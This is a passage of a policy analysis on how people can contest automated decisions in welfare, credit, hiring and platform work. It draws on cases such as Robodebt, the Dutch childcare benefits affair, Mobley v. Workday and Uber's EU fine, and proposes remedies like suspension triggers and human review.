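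The warehouse will probably keep reporting the other woman's wages under Joan's number, because the wrong digit is still in its payroll. The December comparison would then stop Joan's benefit again. A typed note on her file won't prevent this if the software never checks notes. The agency needs to block this match until the warehouse has corrected the number. Blocking every wage match for Joan would also hide her own wages if she takes a job next year.

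The agency could reimburse Joan's $50 late fee if she proves she paid it, or pay everyone in her position a fixed sum. A fixed sum will be too much for some people and too little for others, but assessing $50 claims one at a time could easily cost more than the claims are worth.

If the agency closes the case when the clerk enters the ruling, nobody will look for the steps that failed. It would be safer for one caseworker to keep the case open until Joan has her money, the debt collector has confirmed that it has stopped collecting, and the next comparison has been run without flagging her again.

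### Payment while an appeal is open

The agency would have much less to put right for Joan if it had kept paying her until the tribunal ruled. Under this arrangement, called interim protection, the payment or service continues while an appeal is open, and the agency does not collect the disputed debt. A hearing held before payments stop protects her only until the hearing officer decides, and an appeal after that can take months longer.

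Someone has to bear the risk that the payments turn out to be wrong. The choices for a six-month appeal at $640 a month are as follows.

| During the appeal | If the claimant is right | If the agency is right |
|---|---|---|
| Payment stops, and the agency pays arrears if it loses | She goes without $3,840 until the ruling | Nobody loses |
| Payment continues, and she repays if she loses | Nobody loses | She owes $3,840, and the agency loses what it can't collect |
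| Payment continues, and she keeps it whatever happens | Nobody loses | The agency loses $3,840 |

If 60 of every 100 appellants are right, as in the example of the agency's letters, stopping payment withholds $230,400 from people who are entitled to it. Continuing payment gives $153,600 to people who are not entitled to it, or $76,800 if the agency later recovers half. Deciding appeals in 20 days would cut that $153,600 to about $17,000, so faster appeals reduce the risk under any of these rules.

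The main objection is that people with hopeless cases will appeal just to keep receiving payments. Another 100 such appeals would cost $384,000 over six months. A duty to repay discourages these appeals, but it also frightens people like Joan, who can't be sure of winning and can't afford a debt of $3,840. An agency could limit repayment to people who knew, or should have known, that they weren't entitled.

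Pausing collection is an easier choice for disputed past debts, because it only delays the agency's recovery of the money. In its *Report* (2023), the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme recommended that Australia's welfare agency neither start nor continue recovering a debt while someone disputes it, unless the law expressly allows it. The scheme had collected hundreds of thousands of debts that nobody owed.

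### Robodebt

Australia's Department of Human Services ran the scheme that became known as Robodebt from 2015 to 2019. It compared the earnings that benefit recipients had declared with those that employers had reported to the tax office. The department had long made such comparisons, but its staff had taken the 20,000 or so most suspicious files each year, contacted the recipients and, if necessary, asked employers for details. The new scheme was to cover 866,857 discrepancies from three financial years with as little staff involvement as possible, according to the royal commission's overview, reprinted in Tasmanian Times' *Report* (2023). It was part of a package that the government expected to save A$1.7 billion over five years.

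Australian law based a person's benefit on what she actually earned in each fortnight, but employers had to report only an annual total. If a recipient didn't explain a discrepancy, the software divided that total evenly among the fortnights in the period the employer gave, a method known as income averaging.

Suppose a student earns A$1,000 a fortnight for half the year, loses her job, and claims a benefit of A$550 a fortnight for the other half. Under a simplified rule, her benefit falls by 50 cents for every dollar she earns above A$150 in a fortnight. Her employer reports A$13,000 for the whole year.

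| Each fortnight | First 13 fortnights | Last 13 fortnights |
|---|---|---|
| Real earnings | A$1,000 | A$0 |
| Averaged earnings | A$500 | A$500 |
| Benefit she received | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on real earnings | None | A$550 |
| Benefit due on averaged earnings | None | A$375 |

The student declared her income correctly and owes nothing, but the software calculates an overpayment of A$175 in each of the last 13 fortnights, or A$2,275 in total. The department could add a 10% penalty, which would bring the bill to A$2,502.50. Peter Whiteford, a professor of social policy, warned about this error in 2017. He told ANU Reporter that he had thought at the time, "they can't possibly have done that".

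The department now required recipients to disprove a debt instead of having to prove it itself. They sometimes needed payslips from five years earlier, although the department's website had told people to keep them for only six months and some employers had since closed. To get people to respond online, the department left its compliance team's phone number out of the letters. In pilots in 2015, only about 40% of people made contact. Some people logged in and confirmed the yearly total, which was correct, without any warning that the department would average it and bill them.

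The legal magazine LSJ reports that by Christmas 2016 the department was sending more than 20,000 notices a week. The department deducted debts from people's current benefits, used debt collectors and took tax refunds.

Some people appealed and won. In March 2017 Terry Carney, a law professor who sat on the Administrative Appeals Tribunal, ruled that averaging was an unlawful way to raise a debt, according to The Canberra Times. In *Questions on the Robodebt Royal Commission*, Shorten told parliament that tribunal members had questioned its legal basis since 2016. He was a Labor minister attacking his opponents, but the commission also concluded that the tribunal had done nothing to hinder the scheme.

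A tribunal ruling settled only the debt under review. The department did not appeal against Carney's ruling, so no court had to consider his reasoning. The tribunal did not routinely publish such decisions, so the next person with an averaged debt could hardly cite one. The commission later recommended that the tribunal's successor publish significant rulings of this kind and that officials bring them to the attention of senior staff.

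Officials also hid the problem from people who could have stopped the scheme. Government lawyers had warned in late 2014 that averaging might be unlawful, but the proposal that went to Cabinet did not mention the warning. The National Anti-Corruption Commission's *Operation Myrtleford* (2026) found that one official, Mark Withnell, had intentionally misled colleagues preparing that proposal, and that another, Serena Wilson, had intentionally misled the Commonwealth Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about the government. The Commission cleared four other people of corruption. It did not refer Withnell or Wilson for prosecution because there was too little admissible evidence.

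The department had paused the online system in January 2017 to improve how it worked for recipients. In April, a month after Carney's ruling, the Ombudsman concluded that the system was consistent with the law, and the department restarted it. The system stopped only after the government's Solicitor-General advised in September 2019 that averaging did not comply with social security law.

The Federal Court found the scheme unlawful later that year. According to an overview by the financial regulator APRA (2024), in 2020 the government reduced to zero every debt based even partly on averaging. It also settled a class action. TRT World's *Australia to pay $310 million to victims* breaks that settlement down into more than A$720 million in debts unlawfully claimed, A$400 million in unlawful demands and A$112 million in compensation for 400,000 people. The compensation averaged A$280 per person.

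After the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme uncovered new evidence, the Australian government agreed in September 2025 to pay a further A$475 million, subject to court approval. The Independent's *Australia agrees record payout for victims of illegal Robodebt scheme* puts the total at about A$2.4 billion, including A$1.76 billion in cancelled and refunded debts. It reports that more than 440,000 people were affected, while the Prime Minister of Australia gave a figure of over 500,000 in *Final report of the Royal Commission into the Robodebt Scheme*. The commission found that the scheme had led to at least three suicides.

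### The Dutch childcare benefits affair

Dutch parents had even less success with their appeals, because for years the courts accepted the rule that was ruining them financially. The Dutch tax authority paid childcare benefit in advance and checked later whether parents had been entitled to it. From 2013 it used risk-scoring software to choose which applications to check. Amnesty International's *Xenophobic Machines* (2021) reports that the software took nationality into account and that the officials who checked an application weren't told why it had a high score.

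If a parent could not prove that she had paid her full share of the childcare costs, the authority often reclaimed the whole year's benefit. Suppose childcare cost €12,000, the benefit covered €10,000, and the parent could prove she had paid €1,500 of her €2,000 share. The authority would often have demanded the full €10,000, whereas a proportionate rule would have reduced her benefit in line with the costs she could prove and reclaimed about €417.

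Until October 2019 the Council of State, the highest court for these disputes, held that the law required this. A lower court could check whether the mother had proof of her €2,000, but if she didn't, it had little room to consider whether losing €10,000 was a reasonable consequence. Each lost appeal also gave the authority another judgment in its favour. The Council then ruled that the authority could take the circumstances into account. *Ongekend onrecht* ("Unprecedented Injustice", 2020), the report of a parliamentary inquiry, blamed the courts as well as parliament and the tax authority, and the government resigned in January 2021.

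Compensation has been slow. About 69,000 people applied, and the government has recognised more than 43,000 as victims, according to Rijksoverheid's *Kabinet zet in op verder opschalen van aanvullende schaderoutes* (2026). They received over €40,000 on average. The last of them got the result of the main assessment in early 2026, more than six years after the Council of State changed its position. About 7,400 parents were still contesting their results in February, according to Rijksoverheid's *Alle gedupeerde ouders hebben de integrale beoordeling doorlopen* (2026).

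Parents who lost more, such as a home or a job, can claim further damages. About 19,000 had done so by March 2026, and 3,300 had received compensation. Roughly 9,000 were waiting for a committee that would have needed another 15 years to help them all, so the government asked them to switch to one of two faster routes based on standard amounts.

Four in five claimants choose the slower of those two routes, in which a foundation first listens to their story. According to Hart van Nederland's *Toeslagenherstel dreigt weer te vertragen, staatssecretaris grijpt opnieuw in*, the foundation was closing about 300 cases a month in September but needed to close at least 675 a month to make everyone an offer by the end of 2027. That target implies about 10,000 open cases, which would take until mid-2029 to close at the September rate.

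The government may also have compensated many people it had not wronged. Hart van Nederland's *Duizenden toeslagenouders kregen onterecht compensatie, hoeven niets terug te betalen* (2026) reports that sources close to the assessments told the newspaper NRC that the finance ministry had wrongly recognised at least 20,000 parents as victims. Each received at least €30,000, for a total of at least €600 million, which the ministry will not reclaim. The count of 20,000 is unofficial, but if it is right, nearly half of the people recognised as victims should not have been. NRC also found that officials had ignored internal warnings and that real victims had waited longer as a result.

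Poor use of records seems to explain part of this. The government had assumed that the tax authority stopped many benefits without warning. Welingelichte Kringen's *Gezin dat helemaal geen slachtoffer toeslagenschandaal was kreeg toch 7 ton* summarises a case in which a court accepted that the authority's log of letters showed it had repeatedly asked for proof from a family that later received about €690,000. Auditors did not examine that log until 2025. The family's lawyer disputes the court's reasoning and expects to appeal.

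Australia could cancel people's debts much faster than the Netherlands could because it could identify each debt by how the department had calculated it. Some of the Dutch demands were correct and others were far too large, so somebody had to look at each file.

A ruling in The Hague on 25 November 2026 shows how far the effects of one decision can spread. The authority had reclaimed, offset or withheld more than €200,000 from a mother of three, some of it correctly. To pay the debt, it took money from her housing and health-care benefits and, from 2017, part of her wages. That continued until 2022, according to De Dagelijkse Standaard's *Kinderen van toeslagenmoeder die €197.092 kreeg, winnen nu zelf van de Staat*. She said she had lost her home twice.

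The state eventually paid her €197,092 and her children a total of €22,000. The court held that the state was also liable for the children's own losses, because it could have foreseen the harm to the family and had taken too little account of them. It called the case exceptional, so other children cannot automatically rely on the ruling. Three members of parliament questioned the government about the ruling the following week (Van Dijk, Ergin and Mathlouti, 2026, *Een uitspraak van de Rechtbank Den Haag*).

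### Correcting a case and correcting a rule

A caseworker who restores Joan's benefit corrects her case, but the rule that caused the error still applies to everyone else. Tighter matching wouldn't have helped her, since every detail in the warehouse's report matched hers. To prevent similar errors, the agency would have to change the rule that lets a match stop a payment before anyone has asked the recipient about it.

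A caseworker usually can't change that rule, and the people who can may never hear about Joan's case. The agency therefore has to record why it lost each appeal, not just that the decision was overturned, because "wrong person", "wrong amount" and "unlawful method" need different responses.

An agency can also deliberately confine a ruling to one case. In the early 1980s the US Social Security Administration obeyed federal appeal courts in the cases it lost but told its staff not to apply some of those rulings to other claimants. This practice, called nonacquiescence, can be defensible for a short time, for example while two courts disagree and a higher one has yet to decide. But two people with the same facts then get different results because only one could afford to sue.

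### When reversals should stop the system

An agency can decide before launch what would make it suspend a system, when nobody yet has savings or a reputation to protect. Three triggers would cover most of the failures described here:

- a tribunal or court rules that the method itself is unlawful
- reversals, as a share of all decisions, exceed the error rate the agency accepted at launch
- reversals with the same cause rise well above their usual number

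A single ruling that a method is unlawful is enough to activate the legal trigger, because the same problem affects everyone the method is applied to. Carney's decision would have activated it 30 months before the Solicitor-General's advice.

The second trigger uses the fact that every correct reversal identifies an error. Suppose an agency's software stops 10,000 payments, 800 of them wrongly. If the agency correctly reverses 600 of the stops, it knows that at least 6% were wrong, and it would have to act if it had promised an error rate of no more than 5%. But if an unclear letter means that only 200 people win a reversal, the known error rate is 2%, even though the software made the same mistakes. A low reversal rate therefore doesn't show that a system is accurate. To learn how often MiDAS was wrong, Michigan would have needed to re-check decisions nobody had appealed.

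For the third trigger, the agency needs to allow for chance. If wrong-person matches normally lead to four reversals a month, chance alone would produce ten or more in only about one month in 120. Ten is a reasonable point at which to stop and look for a cause, such as a faulty batch of employer reports.

Suspending a system is expensive when it is mostly right. In the earlier example, each day of delay costs the agency $276,000 in payments to people who no longer qualify. The agency can reduce that cost by suspending only the step that causes the harm. The software could keep comparing wages and sending questions to recipients, while a person approves any decision to stop payments or claim a debt. If one employer's reports are faulty, the agency only needs to set those reports aside.

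Someone without a savings target should decide when the system restarts and have to confirm in writing that the original problem is gone. Robodebt's managers improved how the system worked for recipients during the 2017 pause, but left the income averaging in place.

None of these triggers would have stopped the Dutch demands before 2019, because parents were losing their appeals. An agency also needs a way to notice when a rule that is working as intended produces absurd results. It could review any case where it reclaims more than, say, five times the amount in dispute. The childcare example would qualify, because €10,000 is 20 times the missing €500.

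### Whether appeals protect a bad system

Some critics argue that individual appeals help a bad system survive. Marc Galanter made the general point in *Why the "Haves" Come Out Ahead* (1974). An organisation that fights the same kind of case repeatedly can settle the ones it expects to lose and let the others go to judgment. The person on the other side has only one case and will sensibly accept a settlement, so the law gradually moves in the organisation's favour.

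An agency can have a financial incentive to correct only the cases that people appeal. Suppose it issues 100,000 false debts of A$2,000 each, and 5% of the recipients appeal and win. If it corrects only those cases, it gives up A$10 million and can still pursue A$190 million. The people most likely to challenge the system no longer have a reason to, and a minister can cite their refunds as evidence that the safeguards work.

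Without appeals, outsiders might never learn how a system reaches its decisions. An appeal can force an agency to show its calculation to somebody independent. Carney could identify the legal flaw in Robodebt because a recipient had brought a case to him. People in Idaho and Michigan also exposed hidden methods by contesting their own treatment. Removing appeals would let the agency keep the full A$200 million and give it even less reason to change.

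Appeals expose bad systems, but this may take years and doesn't by itself correct them. Publishing tribunal rulings would help other claimants and their lawyers use them. A stronger measure would give an agency that loses on a point of law 60 days either to appeal to a court or to apply the ruling to everyone in the same position.

Under the duty, an agency that disagrees with a tribunal's decision can appeal, and needs only to pause the disputed stops and debts in the meantime. This meets the fair objection that one tribunal member may be wrong, and that a national benefit system should not change every time a member takes an unusual view. An agency that appeals should pay the claimant's legal costs, because she has already won and it is the agency that needs a higher court's ruling.

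## Credit and employment: the rules and failures of each

People refused a loan or a job usually have no tribunal to go to, so a duty to apply tribunal rulings to everyone would do little for them. Borrowers and workers mostly deal with private companies, and what they can demand depends on the laws written for each field. American credit law entitles people to reasons and a way to correct the record, while the newest employment laws focus on who makes the decision.

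### Reasons for refusing a loan

Peter Lund applies for a $12,000 car loan. Two years ago he paid off a furniture loan by bank transfer, but the furniture company credited his last $2,300 to another customer and reported him to the credit bureaus as in default. The car lender's software gives him 200 points, below the pass mark of 260, and refuses him the loan.

Under the Equal Credit Opportunity Act, a lender normally has 30 days after receiving a complete application to tell the applicant its decision. If it refuses credit, it must also give the specific, principal reasons or tell the applicant that they can ask for them. Under Regulation B, which implements the Act, the lender cannot simply say that the applicant failed to reach the qualifying score.

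The regulation's official commentary describes one way to find the reasons. The lender compares the applicant's points for each factor with the average among people who scored at or slightly above the pass mark, and lists the factors with the largest shortfalls.

| Factor | Peter's points | Average just above the pass mark | Shortfall |
|---|---|---|---|
| Past defaults | 20 | 90 | 70 |
| Share of credit limits in use | 45 | 60 | 15 |
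| Time in current job | 40 | 45 | 5 |
| Income | 95 | 70 | None |

The default is the main reason, since he would have had 270 points with an average record. Naming the main reason is harder when factors interact. If a model takes off 70 points only for people who have both a default and a new job, removing either factor would restore all 70, so the lender has to choose which to list first.

The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau addressed such models in two circulars. In 2022 it stated that a lender cannot excuse vague reasons by pointing to the complexity of its algorithm, and in 2023 that a lender may not tick the nearest item on the bureau's sample form if the real reason is something else. The bureau withdrew 67 guidance documents in May 2025, so anyone citing either circular should first check its current status. The duty to give specific and accurate reasons comes from the Act and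 the regulation, so it does not depend on the circulars.

The duty does not require a lender to explain how a factor counted against the applicant. Peter's letter can use the sample form's wording, "delinquent past or present credit obligations with others", without naming the furniture company.

### How a dispute becomes a code

A different law, the Fair Credit Reporting Act, requires a lender that refuses an applicant because of a credit report to tell him which bureau supplied it. The applicant then has 60 days to request a free copy, and he can dispute anything inaccurate. Peter sees the furniture company's entry and sends the bureau a letter with the bank statement that shows his payment.

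The bureau usually has 30 days to investigate. It must notify the furniture company within five business days, pass on all relevant information, and correct or delete anything that is wrong or that it can't verify. As written, these rules are stronger than anything Joan's agency offered her.

In practice, an employee or a program at the bureau turns the letter into a form on e-OSCAR, an electronic system the bureaus share. The form has a code for the type of dispute and room for a short comment. In a 2012 study, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau found that the three national bureaus sent about 85% of disputes to the companies that had supplied the data, generally without the consumers' documents. The system now accepts attachments, but that doesn't ensure anyone opens them.

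The furniture company then compares the form with its own records. Its file and the bureau's both have Peter's name, his date of birth and a default of $2,300, so the company replies that it has verified the debt, and the bureau keeps the entry.

Matching is a sensible check for loans placed on the wrong person's file. If the bureau had put a stranger's loan on Peter's file, the lender's records would show a different date of birth. But matching can't expose an error in the lender's own records, because it only compares them with the bureau's copy.

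A federal appeal court examined this kind of check in *Johnson v. MBNA* (2004). The bank held Linda Johnson responsible for about $17,000 in credit card debt. She said that the account was her husband's and that she was only an authorised user. When she disputed the debt, the bank's employees confirmed that her name and address matched their computer records, which listed her as responsible, but did not look for the original application. The court upheld a jury award of $90,300. It held that the law requires a reasonable investigation, and that an employee who looked further might have had to tell the credit bureaus that the bank could not verify who owed the money.

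Credit bureaus have their own duty to investigate disputes. In *Cushman v. Trans Union* (1997), another appeal court held that a bureau may have to do more than repeat what the creditor tells it. The bureau expected its clerks to complete ten investigations an hour, or one every six minutes, but just reading a four-page dispute takes about ten minutes at the reading speeds used earlier.

The problem persisted long after both rulings. In January 2025 the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau ordered Equifax, one of the three national credit bureaus, to pay $15 million after finding, among other things, that it had ignored documents consumers sent with their disputes. Equifax settled without admitting the findings.

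Disputes fix many credit report errors. The Federal Trade Commission reported in 2012 that 21% of the 1,001 people in its study had a report changed after they disputed it, and that about 5% moved into a better risk category. Given these results, a bureau can't reasonably treat most complaints as attempts to erase real debts, though the study doesn't show how many valid disputes failed.

If Peter borrows from another lender at 14% instead of 7%, he pays about $2,500 more over five years. An employee paid $30 an hour could read the evidence in a dispute in ten minutes, at a cost of $5, so reading every dispute would pay for itself if one in 500 revealed an error like his. But the savings would go to Peter rather than the furniture company, which is probably why the company settles for matching.

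If he finally wins and the bureau deletes the entry, he can ask it to notify lenders that recently received the old report. But neither Act requires the car lender to reopen his application, so he has to apply again and hope that the car and the interest rate are still available.

### The EU's Consumer Credit Directive

European borrowers are gaining the review that Peter lacks. The EU's Consumer Credit Directive (2023/2225), whose rules apply from 20 November 2026, covers most consumer loans up to €100,000, including many "buy now, pay later" deals but not mortgages. When a lender's assessment of whether someone can repay involves automated processing of personal data, the borrower can demand human intervention. That includes:

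- a clear explanation of the assessment, including the logic and risks of the automated processing
- a chance to give their own point of view
- a review of both the assessment and the decision on the loan

A lender that refuses someone must tell them about the automated processing and how to contest the result. This applies whenever the credit assessment involves automated processing, even if a clerk also took part. A bank can still argue that a clerk's brief confirmation takes the refusal outside Article 22 of the GDPR. Unlike in the SCHUFA case, the borrower doesn't have to show how strongly the lender relied on a score.

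The directive sets no deadline for the review, and the lender reviews its own decision. A more immediate problem is that the directive does not by itself bind a private lender. Member states had to write its rules into national law by November 2025, and where a legislature is late, a refused borrower may still have to rely on Article 22 and older national law. France adopted the rules by ordinance in September 2025, and they apply from 20 November 2026.

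### A rejected applicant has nobody to ask

Derek Mobley says that employers using personnel software from the American company Workday rejected him for more than 100 jobs, in several cases within hours of his application (Infobae, *Demandan a Workday por presunta discriminación de su software de IA*, 2026). A refused borrower would have received a letter with reasons each time, but American federal law gives job applicants no general right to one.

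An applicant who replies to the rejection may reach an unattended mailbox. A recruiter who answers may not know why the software ranked him low. The software's supplier has no contract with him and will send him back to the employer. There has been little litigation over employers' use of such tools, and experts think this may be because many applicants don't know employers use them, according to Boursorama's *Workday affirme que des millions de candidats à un emploi ne peuvent*.

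A bank can reverse a loan refusal without taking the loan away from anyone else, but an employer that discovers a mistake may already have given the job to another applicant. A review of a hiring decision therefore has to happen while the post is open.

Human review need not take long. Suppose 400 people apply for a job and the software puts forward 20. Reading the other 380 applications at six minutes each would take a person 38 hours. If the employer instead tells those 380 people why the software passed them over and gives them two days to object, and 5% do, someone has to read 19 applications, which takes less than two hours. Far more than 5% might object, but even at 30%, the work would take under 12 hours.

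Under the Fair Credit Reporting Act, an American employer that plans to reject someone because of a background report from an outside company must first give him a copy, so that he can point out mistakes before the decision. The Act gives the job applicant more protection here than it gave Peter, who saw his report only after the refusal.

The law is unsettled on whether an AI score counts as a consumer report under the Fair Credit Reporting Act. In a 2024 circular, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau said the Act could cover scores that outside companies supply about workers, but it withdrew the circular in May 2025. In January 2026, two job applicants sued Eightfold, a hiring-software company, on a similar theory. If they are right, applicants could see and dispute some of the information the software used about them.

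From January 2027, Colorado's SB 26-189 should give some rejected applicants an explanation and a human review, within the limits described earlier. Elsewhere in the United States, an applicant who suspects the software was at fault usually has to sue.

### Mobley v. Workday

Mobley sued Workday in 2023, and other applicants later joined him. Their case rests mainly on disparate impact, the rule that a neutral-looking practice can be unlawful if it disproportionately excludes a protected group without adequate justification. If a tool puts forward 40% of younger applicants and 28% of older ones with similar qualifications, the gap could support a claim even if nobody intended it.

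Discrimination law applies mainly to employers, so the applicants had to explain why a software company should be liable for rejections. In 2024 the judge, Rita Lin, accepted that Workday could be an "agent" of its customers. According to Akin Gump's summary of her ruling, it was plausible that the customers had delegated to Workday the job of rejecting and advancing candidates.

She has since let most of the case continue. In March 2026 she held that federal age discrimination law protects job applicants as well as employees, HR Dive reported. On 22 June she allowed claims under California law, because the applicants alleged that Workday designed and ran the tools from its California headquarters. Maatman, Brown and Underwood, in *California Federal Court Grants In Part And Denies In Part Workday’s Motion*, explain that Workday's liability on those claims does not depend on whether its customers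 are liable. In July she refused to let Workday appeal immediately on the age claims, according to Law360's *Mobley v. Workday, Inc*.

These rulings decide which claims may go forward, not whether Workday's software discriminates. The company denies that it does, and told HR Dive that its tools do not make hiring decisions and that its customers keep full control.

The next dispute is whether the applicants can sue as a group. In May 2025 Judge Lin provisionally approved a collective that people could choose to join for the age claims, and more than 15,000 did. The applicants also want nationwide classes for race, sex, age and disability. On 10 November 2026 Workday opposed those classes and asked Judge Lin to dissolve the collective, as Bot Mutiny's *Workday Asks Judge to Block AI Hiring Class Action* (2026) reports from the filings.

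Workday's brief describes three separate features: one compares a CV with a job posting, another measures how well an application fits the job, and a third finds past applicants for recruiters. Each customer chooses which to switch on. Workday argues that no common answer is possible because hundreds of employers used the tools differently, and that there is no evidence that a feature scored most of the 15,000 applicants. It adds that the applicants' expert did not analyse age, because the data the parties exchanged contains no ages, and gave no opinion on what caused the rejections.

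That is a serious problem for the applicants, since nobody can compare selection rates by age without knowing people's ages. But some of Workday's evidence also shows why they needed a lawsuit. According to the brief, applicants described the same rejection or silence from the 112 employers that had enabled a feature as from nearly 500 that had not, so people outside the company can't tell whether the software scored them.

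The judge plans to hear both motions on 9 March 2027. If she dissolves the collective, Workday wants the claims of those who joined dismissed but the applicants left free to sue individually, Infobae reports. Few are likely to sue, because a lawyer and a statistician could easily cost more than one applicant would win. Even a victory for the whole group would not require anyone to reconsider Mobley's applications one by one.

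### When an app closes a driver's account

A driver whose account is closed knows what he has lost, and often who closed it, but he may not know why. In Amsterdam, drivers for the ride-hailing companies Uber and Ola, several of them British, used their right to see their personal data to find out. The drivers' union ADCU and the campaign group Worker Info Exchange supported them.

The Amsterdam Court of Appeal decided three linked cases on 4 April 2023. One concerned drivers whom Uber had shut out for alleged fraud, and in another, drivers wanted to know how Uber matched them with passengers, set fares and calculated ratings (WageIndicator, *April 2023*). The disputed decisions across the three cases included managing, fining and dismissing workers (Turner, 2023). The court largely granted the drivers' requests for information (Metikoš, 2023, *Leg het me nog één keer uit*).

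Uber argued in the fraud case that its software only flagged suspicious behaviour, which a specialist team in Kraków then reviewed. The lower court accepted this, but the appeal court called the human involvement "not… much more than a purely symbolic act". Nobody had heard the drivers' side, and Uber had not shown that its reviewers could change the outcome. Three of the four decisions therefore counted as solely automated, which entitled those drivers to meaningful information about how Uber had reached its decisions.

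Uber also argued that an explanation would reveal trade secrets and help fraudsters. The court held that trade secrets could not justify withholding information relevant to explaining the decisions, according to Eurofound (2023). Uber could identify the suspicious trips without revealing what made its software flag them, just as a bank can identify a payment it has blocked.

Even after winning, the drivers did not get their explanation promptly. According to ADCU's *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*, a lower court found in October 2023 that Uber had not complied for two drivers, from the UK and Portugal. It ordered Uber to pay €584,000 in penalties, equal to 146 days at €4,000 a day, plus €4,000 for each further day. Without a daily penalty, Uber would have had little reason to comply quickly.

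### The €825 million fine

The Dutch data protection authority has since imposed a much larger penalty on Uber, a fine of €824,990,000. It oversees Uber in the EU because the company has its European headquarters in the Netherlands. Hunton's *Dutch DPA Fines Uber Over Automated Decisions Affecting Drivers* dates the announcement to 21 August 2026. EDPB's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, from the body that coordinates Europe's data protection authorities, confirms the amount and reports that the conduct took place between 2018 and 2022, that Uber has stopped it, and that Uber's appeal is pending.

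The fine began with complaints from 171 French drivers and concerns different decisions from the Amsterdam rulings, which involved human reviewers who did too little. *Automated decisions* (2026), by the French authority CNIL, reports that the Dutch authority found a "complete absence of human intervention" when software suspended drivers for suspected fraud, and when it suspended or permanently removed them for low ratings. The Dutch authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about the automation.

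Uber disputes part of this. In a Reuters report carried by Euronext, it said that fraud suspensions were usually brief, that it did not permanently close those accounts without human review, and that it had never automated permanent removals. Uber's statement is compatible with the regulator's position on fraud, where the regulator objected only to temporary suspensions, but contradicts it on drivers with low ratings.

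The appeal may also test how serious a temporary block has to be. A driver who earns €150 a day loses €600, which could be his rent, if he is blocked for four days, but very little if Uber unblocks him after an hour. The case for letting software block an account immediately is therefore much stronger when the block lasts an hour than when it lasts a week.

The fine was about 1.85% of Uber's worldwide turnover for 2025, according to IO+'s *Uber fined €825M* (2026). That is large enough to concern any company that runs a similar system. But the money goes to the state, and a driver who lost income has to claim damages separately.

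### The Platform Work Directive

The EU's Platform Work Directive (2024/2831) now sets more specific rules for such workers. It covers people who find work through digital platforms that organise it, such as ride-hailing and delivery apps, and many of its protections against automated management apply to the self-employed as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to write the directive into national law, though IO+ described them as still working on this in August.

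Under the directive, a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account, or any decision that harms the worker equally. The platform also has to do the following:

- give written reasons for such a decision, at the latest on the day it takes effect
- provide a contact person with the competence, training and authority to discuss it
- reply in writing within two weeks if the worker asks for a review
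- correct a decision that infringes the worker's rights, or pay adequate compensation if it can't

The platform must give staff who oversee the systems the authority to override them, and must not punish staff for doing so. The review rules exclude self-employed people who count as business users under a 2019 EU regulation, which has its own complaint procedure.

The directive avoids disputes over whether a decision was "solely" automated by listing the decisions that people must make. Software can still allocate trips, calculate ratings and recommend a suspension. A platform could therefore hire someone to approve the recommended suspensions without reviewing them. The directive does not say how long that person must spend on each case or require them to hear from the driver first, so a worker's best evidence of a token decision may be a written reason that repeats the software's reason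 code.

Platforms would need an employee on duty at all hours so that they could act without delay when a passenger reports an assault at two in the morning. Covering all 168 hours of the week takes about five full-time employees, which is a small expense for a large platform. A small platform might need to share the service with others, or national law might have to allow very short emergency blocks.

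### California's law on dismissal by software

On 30 September 2026 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed SB 947, known as the No Robo Bosses Act. From 1 July 2027, employers may not rely solely on an automated system to discipline or dismiss someone. If they rely on it "primarily", they must have a human corroborate the decision.

Under GovBuddy's text of *SB 947* (2026), the reviewer can corroborate the software's output with the data behind it or with other evidence, such as personnel files, the employee's work or interviews with witnesses. The employer may not use output for the decision if it can't be corroborated or if the reviewer finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading. An employer that relies primarily on the software must tell the employee so in writing, state that a human confirmed the result, and name someone to contact. On request, it must also describe the employee's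 own data that the system used.

The weak point is the choice of evidence used to corroborate a decision. Suppose warehouse software recommends dismissing a packer for 40 parcels that a colleague missorted while using her login. A manager opens the log, counts 40 errors under her name and corroborates the decision. Like the furniture company, he has checked a record against itself. Asking the packer would have revealed the mix-up, but the law does not require him to ask her, and it gives her no right to appeal.

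It protects public and private employees, but not job applicants or independent contractors, so it will not cover most ride-hailing drivers in California. Proposition 22, a ballot measure that California voters passed in 2020, treats those drivers as contractors if the companies meet certain conditions. It entitles them to an appeals process when a company ends their contract, but does not require a human to decide the appeal.

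A broader bill would have covered contractors, hiring, promotions and job assignments, according to National Law Review's *The Robots Are Here! California Enacts AI Restrictions For the Workplace*. Newsom vetoed it in 2025, objecting that it imposed notice duties on businesses using "even the most innocuous tools" (Elletson, 2025, *Calif. Gov. Vetoes Regulation Of AI In Employment Decisions*). His objection to the notices is reasonable, since workers who receive one for every scheduling program will stop reading them, but it doesn't explain leaving out people who lose their whole income when an app removes them.

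Lawmakers also narrowed the 2026 bill. The amendments in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that an earlier version covered the "deactivation" of workers' accounts and would have let workers sue for damages themselves. The state's Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors enforce the final law.

Once someone proves that an employer used software for a "disciplinary or deactivation decision", the employer has to show that it did not rely primarily on the software or that it followed the rules. That condition omits termination, a gap left over from editing, although the end of the same sentence mentions it. An employer that has dismissed someone might therefore argue that the burden of proof stays with the other side. Courts may well reject that reading, but the legislature could remove the doubt by adding "termination" to the condition.

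Employers may still use software to monitor staff, score them and recommend dismissals. They may rely primarily on it if someone corroborates the result. The law does not define "primarily", as National Law Review's *California's 'No Robo Bosses Act'* points out, so a manager who gives the score slightly less than half the weight might owe the employee no notice. A union contract can waive the law if it provides other protection from algorithmic management. The law also exempts some aviation and defence work.

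The penalty is $500 per violation. For an employer that dismisses 1,000 people a year on software's advice, corroborating that advice by interviewing each person for an hour at $30 would cost $30,000. If the employer skipped the corroboration and the state caught one violation in 100, the fixed penalties would total $5,000. Prosecutors can also seek punitive damages and legal fees, which will probably do more to change employers' behaviour.

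### What each field could borrow

| | Refused borrower, US federal law | Rejected job applicant, US federal law | Dismissed employee, California from July 2027 | Platform worker, EU directive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Specific reasons | Yes | Generally no | No, but a description of the data on request | Yes, in writing |
| Way to dispute the facts | Yes, usually within 30 days | For background reports | None in SB 947 | Yes, through the review |
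| Human involved before the decision | Not required | Not required | Yes, to corroborate | Yes, to suspend or close an account |
| Fresh look at the decision itself | Not required | Not required | Not required | Yes, with a reply within two weeks |

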